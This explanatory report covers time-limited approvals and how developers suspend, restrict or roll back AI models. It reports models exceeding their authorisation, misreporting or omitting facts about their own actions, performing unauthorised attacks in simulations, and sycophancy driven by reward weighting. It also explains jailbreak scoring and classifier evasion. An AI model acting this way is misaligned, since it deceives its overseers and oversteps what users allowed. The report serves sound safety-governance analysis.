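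Formally, Covis carried much of the burden of proof, because the FDA could withdraw approval if the evidence did not establish that the drug worked. But the failed condition only gave the agency a reason to start proceedings, and Makena stayed on sale until they ended, so Covis benefited from delay even while it was losing the argument. A true sunset would have ended the approval when the trial failed or missed its deadline, and Covis would have had to argue for its return with the drug off the market.

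Congress changed the withdrawal procedure in December 2022, too late for Makena. The same law lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Late trials were a wider problem. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, an audit by the US health department's inspector general, counted 278 accelerated approvals from 1992 to 2021. Of these, 104 had incomplete trials, including 35 with at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between five and nearly twelve years late. Companies that finished their trials took an average of 48 months from approval, according to Medical Economics. A missed deadline is easier to verify than a disputed trial result, so it would make a good trigger for automatic expiry.

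The last dispute was over the wind-down. Covis wanted women who had begun the 21-week course to finish it from existing stock, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. The FDA refused and made the withdrawal effective the same day, though it acknowledged that distributors had already sent out some of the drug. An immediate stop was reasonable here because no one had shown that the drug worked.

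### Glyphosate and the late reviewer

The European Union approves active ingredients in pesticides for a limited time, normally up to 10 years. The manufacturer has to apply for renewal, which can last up to 15 years. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, can extend an approval temporarily if the review is likely to finish after the expiry date.

Extensions can keep an approval in force long after its original term, as happened with glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller. According to the European Commission, the EU first approved it for ten years from July 2002. The approval lasted more than fifteen years because the Commission kept extending it while scientists and governments argued about whether glyphosate causes cancer. The World Health Organization's cancer agency thought it probably did, but the EU's food safety and chemicals agencies disagreed. In 2017 the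 Commission proposed another ten years, failed to win enough support from member states, and settled for five.

The manufacturers applied for the next renewal in December 2019, three years before the approval was due to end. The food safety agency still did not finish its review in time, S&P Global (2022) reported, so the Commission extended the approval by another year. In November 2023 it renewed glyphosate until 2033, with new conditions such as a ban on spraying crops to dry them out before harvest. Member states had again failed to reach a sufficient majority for or against renewal. EU law then obliges the Commission to decide, according to the European Commission (2023), so the divided vote did not end the permission.

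The EU's own agencies eventually judged glyphosate acceptable, so it isn't clear evidence that extensions are dangerous. The fungicide dimoxystrobin is a more troubling case. The Commission extended its approval six times before deciding not to renew it. PAN Europe, a campaign group that had sued over the extensions, says in *EU Court rulings should lead to better regulation of pesticides* that the decision came ten years too late.

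PAN Europe won in November 2025, along with two other groups. The EU's General Court held that extensions are exceptional and that the Commission may not grant them automatically. The Commission must set the length of each extension according to the time the review needs. It must also check whether the manufacturer contributed to the delay, for example by supplying poor data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Plant protection products* (2025). PAN Europe says the Commission has kept proposing extensions for many other substances, now with a separate justification for each.

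The Commission proposes to address the backlog by dropping the end date for many pesticide approvals. In September 2026, member states took a narrower position, backing unlimited approval only for low-risk substances and extending most other terms to 15 years at first and 25 on renewal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers*. The European Parliament has postponed its vote until 2027. Herbert Dorfmann, who is steering the proposal through Parliament, argues that the EU could still review or withdraw an unlimited approval whenever new evidence appeared, according to Boursorama's *Pesticides : le vote sur les autorisations illimitées repoussé à 2027* (2026). That is legally correct, but without an end date someone would have to start the review, as with Makena.

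Parliament's negotiators have also suggested letting withdrawn pesticides stay on the market for up to two years instead of six months, according to ARC2020's *Simplification Sandwich*. Such a long grace period can undo part of what a short approval term achieves.

### Section 215 and the accidental lapse

Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and intelligence investigations. A secret court had to approve each order. Congress set the power to expire in December 2005 but renewed it several times, the first time after an intense debate.

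One renewal produced a substantial reform. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency had used section 215 to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. The power was due to expire in June 2015, so its supporters had to bargain for a new law. Congress let the power lapse for a day, then restored it in a form that prohibited bulk collection.

At the next deadline, 15 March 2020, Section 215 lapsed. The House had passed a renewal, but the Senate had not yet taken it up. The Senate passed an amended version in May by 80 votes to 16. President Trump then threatened a veto, and House leaders cancelled their vote. Both chambers had voted to keep the power in some form, but it expired because they and the president could not agree on one version.

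The lapse was also only partial, because the FBI could keep using section 215 for investigations that had begun before the deadline and for earlier offences. For new cases it returned to an older and narrower law on business records. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent law that applies once the temporary one expires, rather than on the temporary law itself. That may explain why nobody had to compromise in 2020.

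A reviewer can refuse to renew an AI model's permission without much disruption if an older model works nearly as well. But if refusal would leave a hospital with nothing to run its systems on, the reviewer will be under great pressure to renew, whatever the tests show.

### What scholars make of temporary laws

Gersen thinks temporary laws work best against newly recognised risks. People know little about such a risk when it first appears, and they may overreact because a recent disaster is vivid. An end date lets a legislature act at once and decide again when it knows more and people are less alarmed. When the first decision is likely to be right, however, an end date mostly adds the work of deciding twice and gives opponents another chance to defeat the law. Gersen also concedes that legislators may give a law less thought because it is temporary, and then fail to use the better information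 they have at renewal.

Kysar (2011) disputes the main benefit in *Lasting Legislation*, arguing that sunset clauses do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Experience in the United States supports some of this scepticism. In the 1970s, many states passed laws that would close government agencies unless legislators renewed them. Reviewing the agencies took a lot of work, and Gersen quotes the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's view that the reviews abolished only trivial regulations.

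More recent evidence is more favourable to sunset clauses, with a large qualification. Quandt's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarises a 2025 statistical study of American states that he wrote with a co-author. Clauses that applied to agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied considerably between states. Clauses that applied to individual rules were associated with gains only when legislators reviewed the rules seriously and a rule actually lapsed if nobody acted. These are correlations across states and concern economic performance rather than safety, but they are consistent with the importance of *q* in the calculation above.

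Businesses often object that expiring rules make it hard to plan. Sofia Ranchordás, a law professor, replies in *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015) that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary if laws are to keep up with society. But in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes* (2021), she finds that governments often design temporary trials of new rules so poorly that nobody can draw valid conclusions from them. Unless governments plan at the start what to measure, they will have little evidence for deciding whether to renew a rule when it expires.

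### Expiring permissions for AI

Few people have proposed time-limited approval for AI models. One reason is that developers in the United States and the EU can usually release a general-purpose model without a government's approval, so there is no permission to expire. Those who want licences have mostly relied on the power to revoke them. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that an agency should license the most capable AI systems and be able to take the licence away. The agency would have to make the case for withdrawal, as it would under the shutdown bills now before Congress.

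The closest existing law is the EU's AI Act of 2024. Some "high-risk" AI systems, such as those inside medical devices, need a certificate from an outside assessor. The certificate lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system, and the provider has to pass a new assessment to extend it. But many providers of high-risk systems may assess their own systems, and the certificates do not apply to general-purpose models.

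End dates on AI rules are easier to find. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred state and local laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Lawyers call this overriding of state law by federal law *preemption*. After three years the states would have regained their power unless supporters of the bar persuaded Congress to renew it. Developers would not have had to show that their models were safe when the bar expired. Obernolte and Trahan have since introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from adding obligations for AI developers in areas such as outside audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan outlined a version that would override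 only state laws weaker than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports.

The same draft also showed a drawback of putting end dates on useful laws. A 2015 law lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust liability, and the draft would have extended it until 2035. Political objections to a federal cybersecurity agency had helped delay a long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax.

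A sunset on model approvals would need features that drug and pesticide laws lack. Developers replace their models so often that a two-year term would usually outlast the model. If each new version started a new term, the developer might never face a renewal. The permission should probably cover the service rather than the model, so that the end date stays the same when the developer changes models.

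Even frequent reviews would be slow by the industry's standards. If reviews happen every six months and each has an even chance of catching a problem, the formula gives an average exposure of nine months. Events such as a published jailbreak that works reliably, a serious incident or a missed test should therefore end the permission early or trigger an immediate review. The developer should have to report these events, and be penalized for concealing them, because it will often be the first to know.

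Governments would also need enough skilled testers to finish testing on time, or they would end up granting extensions, as the EU did for pesticides. Expiry can end only what the developer still controls, so it could close a hosted service on the due date but would not delete weights that people had already downloaded.

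## Deciding whether a safety finding calls for withdrawal

Most safety findings arrive between scheduled reviews. A researcher, customer or government tester reports that a model has done something dangerous, and the developer has to decide whether to withdraw the model, restrict it, repair it or leave it alone. The report alone is rarely enough to decide. Any other model may be able to produce the same alarming output, and even an unremarkable output may come from a technique that bypasses every safeguard.

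### From a report to a decision

Suppose a researcher reports that a prompt bypassed a hosted model's filters and led it to write a working exploit for a flaw in hospital software.

The developer first has to reproduce the result. Its staff should run the prompt many times on the version that customers use, with every filter on. A prompt that fails once may work when repeated or modified, as Kumari notes in *Explained*, so a few failed attempts don't refute the report. The staff also have to run the exploit, because models sometimes write convincing code that doesn't work.

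The next step is to establish what else the model can do. Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, and the company calls this band of requests a *safety margin*. A minor jailbreak unlocks only requests within the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a particular dangerous behaviour, and a *universal jailbreak* unlocks a whole class of them. The developer can find out which kind it has by trying the technique on other tasks. Testing the model with its safeguards switched off shows how much dangerous behaviour a jailbreak could unlock.

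The developer then gives the same task to other models and to ordinary security tools. It has to choose the comparison carefully, because a model may add a lot to what a search engine offers but nothing to what a rival model offers. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic. Its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question.

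The developer then estimates who could exploit the finding, and how soon. The developer probably has time for a repair if the technique took months of specialist work and only the researcher knows it, but may have none if the technique is on a public forum.

Finally, the developer weighs the drawbacks of each measure. Suspending the model would also take it away from the hospital's security staff, who may be using it to find and fix flaws. A new filter usually disrupts less, but when Anthropic added one to Fable 5 to stop a technique that Amazon researchers had reported, the system began to flag innocent coding and debugging requests more often.

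In an emergency the order changes. If attackers are already using the technique, the developer should restrict access first and complete the analysis afterwards.

### Thresholds in company policies

Many developers have tried to make part of this judgement in advance by setting capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025 and found thresholds in nine of them. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish such a policy and comply with it.

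OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability levels. A model reaches "High" when its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and "Critical" when they create a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI was still using both levels in November 2026. Anthropic has replaced the version of its policy used in the comparison.

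These policies mostly govern future releases, and none of the provisions described here commits a company to withdrawing a model it has already released. "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold", OpenAI writes, until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. This rule covers new deployments but doesn't specify what to do about a model already in use. At the Critical level, OpenAI's duties begin during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Google DeepMind defines its "Critical Capability Levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes precautions. Amazon more broadly promises "appropriate safeguards" whenever evaluations show that a model has crossed a threshold, with no exception for released models. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company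 can't reduce the risk.

Crossing a threshold is a reason for stronger safeguards, but a released model may already have them. A developer that discovers after release that a model has crossed a threshold should ask whether the existing safeguards would have been good enough for a new model at that level. If they wouldn't, then to be consistent the developer must restrict or suspend the released model until they are.

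Thresholds for advanced cyber threats are still hard to set and test, although every member of the Frontier Model Forum names these threats as a key risk, according to the Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Some thresholds have a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it to a world without generative AI. A model that crosses such a threshold therefore stays above it even after every competitor has caught up.

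### Scoring a jailbreak

A threshold describes a model, but many findings concern a way around the model's safeguards. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed four criteria for scoring these, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others:

- *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- *Breadth* is how many different offensive tasks it works on.
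- *Ease of weaponization* is how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker has it.
- *Discoverability* is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The first two describe what the attacker gets, and the others how quickly the jailbreak could become a real problem.

A few days later Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is several times more serious than the one below. Scorers add up the four scores to get a level. They may then raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon, but they may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop there and rate the finding CJS-0.

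The Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026, with nearly the same criteria. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework scores each criterion from 0 to 3, and that capability gain acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the others. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

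Two invented cases show how the Forum's scores work. In the mild one, a prompt posted online gets a model to explain an old blogging-software flaw that free scanners already detect. In the severe one, researchers spend months and a large computing budget finding text that removes a model's safeguards when a user pastes it in front of a request.

| Criterion | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
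| Capability gain | 0: free scanners find the same flaw | 3: the model works as if it had no safeguards |
| Scope | 0: it works for one flaw | 3: it works for finding flaws and, separately, for writing malware |
| Ease of deployment | 2: it takes a few tries | 3: a novice can paste it in |
| Ease of discovery | 3: anyone can look it up | 0: it took months of costly work |
| Total | 5 | 9 |

The mild case scores 5 points but stays at the bottom of the scale because the attacker gains nothing, though the developer should still handle it through its ordinary procedures. The severe case scores 9 points out of 12, but if someone leaks the text, the discovery score rises to 3 and the total to 12 that same day. A leaked version would resemble Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak, which Mitchell (2026) describes in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* as a publicly shared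 prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A developer should therefore plan for a leak even when the discovery score is zero.

A severity score does not determine the response. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise to suspend the model. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) wants the US government to have its own process for collecting jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and choosing a response.

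The baseline in both frameworks moves over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. The lower rating is reasonable when the baseline has moved because defenders also know about the flaw, but less reassuring when a competitor moved it by releasing a poorly protected model.

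### The marginal-risk calculation

*Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what other available tools make possible. A calculation with invented numbers shows how marginal risk affects the case for suspension.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that attackers will use a jailbroken model to cause $5 billion of harm in the next month. The expected harm is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million. If 90% of the attackers could use another model equally well, suspending this one would stop only the remaining 10%, and would avert $10 million of expected harm. In general, a suspension averts

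*pH*(1 − *s*)

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *H* is its size, and *s* is the share that would happen anyway through other models.

A month's suspension is worthwhile only if it costs less than $10 million, including losses to users, and does better than the alternatives. Suppose a new filter would stop 95% of the attacks that a suspension would stop, and would cost $1 million in blocked harmless work. The filter would avert $9.5 million of harm, so suspending the model for the whole month would avert only $0.5 million more. If the filter takes a week to build, it may be best to suspend the model for that week.

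The 90% figure deserves the most scrutiny, because attackers who can switch to another model may not do as well with it. If those who switched succeeded only half as often, the suspension would also avert half of their $90 million in harm, for a total of $55 million. The share should also reflect how much harm each attacker could do, since the few who can't switch may be unusually dangerous or unusually inept.

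One objection is that the probabilities are guesses. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts to estimate the risk factors in one attack scenario, discuss their disagreements and then estimate again. The experts differed greatly in how confident they were. In the invented case, the benefit of suspension would be $1 million if the probability were 0.2% instead of 2%, and $100 million if it were 20%.

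The guess is easier to handle if we first calculate how high *p* must be to justify a suspension. If a month's suspension costs $3 million, it pays for itself when *p* is above 0.6%, because 0.6% of $5 billion is $30 million and a tenth of that is $3 million. People who can't agree on the exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 0.6%.

A more serious objection is that every supplier can argue that attackers would switch to another supplier's model. Suppose the attackers could use any of three companies' models, and a month's suspension would cost each company and its users $30 million. Each company calculates that suspending its model alone would avert only $10 million of harm, so none of them acts. If all three suspended their models together, they would avert the full $100 million of harm at a cost of $90 million. A regulator should therefore calculate the harm across all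 suppliers, as governments in effect did when they phased out CFCs.

Attackers can also choose the supplier with the weakest safeguards. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. An attacker with a small budget would start with the cheaper models, if those models are capable enough for the job. Under a moving baseline, a capable model with weak safeguards makes jailbreaks of every other company's model look less severe.

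### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October in ChatGPT and its coding product Codex. The decision was about the model's tendencies rather than a jailbreak.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within what the user had authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes carried on without asking permission, or used outside tools when that could be unsafe. The other tested how accurately the model reported its own actions, and it sometimes misstated what it had done.

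GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved at finishing long tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI considers it hard to train a model to push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. The improvement and one of the faults may therefore have had the same cause.

OpenAI assessed GPT-6.1 Astra itself, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Scientists quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision, but Fazl Barez of Oxford University wanted independent oversight of such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, pointed out that the available information did not show how likely the model was to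 cause harm.

Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. GPT-6 Astra's results show how much can depend on the choice of test. In a test OpenAI built to see whether a model would exceed its authority when a task was difficult or impossible, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without additional safeguards and GPT-6 Astra never did, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026).

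The UK's AI Security Institute ranked the two models in the opposite order. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute tested the models without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the models may have behaved differently because they recognised the simulation. Still, a company relying on only one set of tests could have reached the wrong conclusion about which model was safer.

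InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to investigate the causes of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems, train the underlying model further and use it for new GPT-6 models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This fault resembles one of those that had stopped the release of GPT-6.1. OpenAI may have had good reason to consider it milder this time, but outsiders would need both models' scores and the pass mark to check.

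Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was much easier than withdrawing it would have been. Customers kept the model they already had, and no business had built anything on the new one. OpenAI gave up about seven weeks of sales of an improved product. OpenAI needed only enough doubt to justify a delay, whereas a company that withdraws a model has to justify disrupting its customers and admit that the release was probably a mistake.

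Withholding a model can also prevent more harm if the model is ahead of its competitors, because attackers have no equal substitute and *s* in the calculation is therefore small. When pre-launch results are ambiguous, releasing the model to a small group first keeps some of these advantages.

### When a suspension should end

A developer that suspends a model needs *exit conditions*, which state what has to happen before the model returns. Recent pauses in training show how vague these can be. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September until it was confident that it had added enough safeguards. It resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An outsider could check whether a model has internet access, but not whether the company's confidence is justified.

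In late November Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks. It will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic has set a date for that decision but no test of sufficient progress. Neither pause took a model away from customers, who would need more definite criteria for a withdrawal.

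The evidence needed to end a suspension depends on the finding. If the finding was a jailbreak, the original technique should fail on the repaired model, and so should variations devised by people who know how the repair works but didn't build it. If the model exceeded its authority, it should pass new tests that the developer didn't use in training. The developer should also measure how much harmless work the repair blocks. If the original finding turns out to be wrong, the suspension should end at once.

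The conditions should state the number of attempts, because a few failures are weak evidence that a technique doesn't work. If a technique fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. An attacker with a 1% chance on each of 100 independent tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic reported that its new classifier blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers might not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Testers should read those answers, because their content matters more than the percentage.

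For the severe jailbreak above, a developer might require that outside testers get no harmful answers in 3,000 attempts across many kinds of attack. An attacker with 100 tries would then have at most about a 10% chance of getting one, if the tests were representative. The developer might also require the new filter to block less than 2% of a fixed set of ordinary coding requests. If the model hadn't passed after 30 days, the developer could restore it for vetted security teams only.

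The developer should write these conditions down when the suspension begins. Later, lost revenue gives it a reason to accept a weak repair, while officials who ordered a suspension may be reluctant to end it because they could be blamed for the next incident. Written conditions also give engineers a target and let customers decide whether to wait or switch suppliers.

The conditions for lifting a suspension should cover what happens if a competitor releases an equally capable model in the meantime. Under the marginal-risk calculation, that release would weaken the case for keeping the model suspended, so one careless company could lead other developers to restore every suspended model. The developer may have good reason to revise the conditions as it learns more, but it should publish and explain each change so that customers and regulators can see when it has lowered the standard.

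## Rolling back or restricting a model the developer hosts

A developer that hosts its own model can act on a safety finding within hours, and it has many options besides switching the model off. O'Brien and colleagues list twenty measures in five groups. The mildest measures restrict who can use the model or how often. Stronger ones restrict what the model can do or what people may use it for, and the most severe shut it down.

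### Choosing a measure

When a few identifiable people cause the harm, the developer can block their accounts or internet addresses. But blocked users may return under another name, and people who reach the model through another company's app are hard to identify. An *allowlist* instead admits only approved customers. It keeps out attackers the developer hasn't identified, but also shuts out most honest users. A developer that draws up the list in advance can keep the model running for users such as emergency services while cutting off everyone else.

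Frequency limits cap how many prompts a customer can send, how many calls the model can make to other software, or how many people can use it. They slow down harm that depends on volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. Each answer is still as dangerous as before, so a cap does little about a model that can design a pathogen. In a hypothetical example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts. Automated agents built on the model, which used to stall a few minutes into each hour, can now run continuously, and someone uses such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on its allowlist. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the attackers and adding more tracking.

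The developer can limit what the model does by filtering dangerous outputs, stopping customers from training their own versions, or preventing the model from setting itself new sub-goals. It can also shorten the *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, which makes long projects harder. These limits work well when the dangerous function is separate from the useful ones, but if attackers and defenders need the same function, removing it takes it away from both.

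Limits on uses bar the model from certain settings. A developer might prohibit customers from putting the model in a self-driving car, offer a narrower version trained for one job, or cut its connections to web browsers and other tools. A written prohibition stops only customers who follow the rules, so it is better at preventing accidents than attacks. The developer also has to know its customers well enough to notice violations.

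A shutdown stops every use of the hosted model, harmful or not, and may break software customers have built on it. Shutting down is the right choice when the developer can't tell which users or functions are dangerous, or can't trust its own controls. In another invented example, attackers break through a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the service for approved customers, but the attackers could hack those customers' accounts, so it closes the model to everyone.

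A developer can combine these measures and adjust them as it learns more. O'Brien and colleagues recommend a low threshold for mild responses, such as extra filtering, and a high one for shutdown, because severe measures do so much damage when the alarm is false.

### A procedure for incidents

A company can only act this quickly if it has prepared. O'Brien and colleagues adapt a procedure from cybersecurity with four phases: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery.

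During preparation, the developer works out how its model might cause a catastrophe and decides what evidence would trigger each response. For biological weapons, the trigger might be proof that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The response might be to keep the current model for safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous one. Each safety-critical customer also needs a fallback, which could be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow for these interruptions, because a promise of nearly constant service would put pressure on the developer to restore a dangerous model.

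The plan also has to specify who can order each measure. Toyota let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord, and O'Brien and colleagues cite this as one way to share the authority to shut down a system.

In the monitoring phase, the developer repeats its capability tests on the released model, scans requests and outputs, and follows reports from users, researchers and the press. Staff sort the alerts into real incidents, harmless activity such as an approved security test, and false alarms. Too many false alarms may lead staff to start ignoring alerts.

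Execution begins once staff have confirmed an incident. They warn the relevant government agencies and other companies, judge how severe the incident is, and contain it before they try to fix the cause. Containment may be as simple as closing one account. The fix may involve retraining the model, which takes longer and requires testing for new problems.

In the most dramatic invented example, a model starts diverting other customers' requests to its own task during the night. An automatic rule cuts off most users once more than 3% of answers are marked unsatisfactory. The head of the security team then consults the company's plan and shuts the model down completely while the chief executive is asleep.

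In the recovery phase, the developer decides whether the model can return to service. O'Brien and colleagues want outside testers to take part, and they set an extremely high bar for restoring any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure. The developer also explains the incident to customers, considers refunds, and investigates why its earlier tests missed the problem.

This framework dates from 2023 and is based on invented cases, so it doesn't show how well companies carry out such a plan. OpenAI published an unusually detailed account of a real case, its rollback of GPT-4o in April 2025.

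### The GPT-4o rollback

GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, was then ChatGPT's main model. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The April update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. It spent the following two days monitoring usage and feedback. By 27 April it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, which OpenAI says quickly reduced much of the harm. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users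 therefore had the faulty version for up to five days.

OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes had each looked beneficial on their own but had combined badly. The company used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI decides how much each one counts. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, where people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user feedback probably made the shift worse.

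An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If only the main signal counts, the honest answer scores higher. If user approval makes up 40% of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.74 and the honest one 0.70, so training pushes the model towards flattery.

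OpenAI's tests missed the problem because none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The standard evaluations generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those from the old one. These users seemed to like the new version, but that was weak evidence because the model's fault was trying too hard to please. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the users' reactions were positive. It later called this the wrong decision, and promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good.

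A rollback doesn't require a diagnosis, so OpenAI could restore the old version before it understood what had gone wrong. It does require an earlier checkpoint without the same fault, and OpenAI had one that people had been using until the week before. A rollback also discards the good parts of an update. OpenAI's update had included work on memory, more recent data and user feedback.

The developer then has to move its traffic in stages, because switching everyone at once could overload the restored version or expose all users to a new fault. Engineers typically load the old weights onto some servers, send those servers a small share of requests, check for errors and gradually increase the share. OpenAI says its rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Changing the system prompt was faster because it didn't involve replacing the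 model.

The surrounding software also has to work with the old model. Instructions written for the new model may affect the old one differently, and a connected tool may require commands in a format that the old model doesn't produce reliably. The developer should save the instructions, filters and tool settings with each checkpoint and restore them together. Companies that have built products on the API may need to make similar changes, possibly without warning.

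### What a classifier costs

A safeguard classifier lets a developer keep the new model and block only part of what it can do. The developer trains a smaller model, the classifier, on examples of harmful and harmless requests. The classifier scores how likely each new request is to be harmful, and if the score is above a threshold, the main model doesn't answer. The developer can later move the threshold, retrain the classifier or exempt a trusted customer without altering the main model's weights.

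Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as the highly capable Mythos 5, but it made no progress on offensive cyber tasks when Anthropic tested it with its classifiers set to block. Those tests didn't include attempts to get around the classifiers. Outside researchers separately spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial.

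The threshold sets the width of the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that the classifier also blocks. A security engineer and an attacker may ask nearly the same question, so the scores of harmful and harmless requests overlap. If the developer blocked only requests that were probably harmful, an attacker could get through by making a request look slightly more innocent. A lower threshold widens the margin, so the classifier usually blocks slightly disguised attacks too. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

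Harmful requests are so rare that even an accurate classifier blocks mostly innocent ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others. One harmful request gets through, and about 50,000 harmless ones are refused. The share of blocked requests that are actually harmful is

99 / (99 + 50,000) ≈ 0.2%

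or about one in 500. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other, as these invented settings show:

| Setting | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through per day | Harmless requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 0.05% | 10 | 5,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 |
| Strict | 99.9% | 2% | 0.1 | 200,000 |

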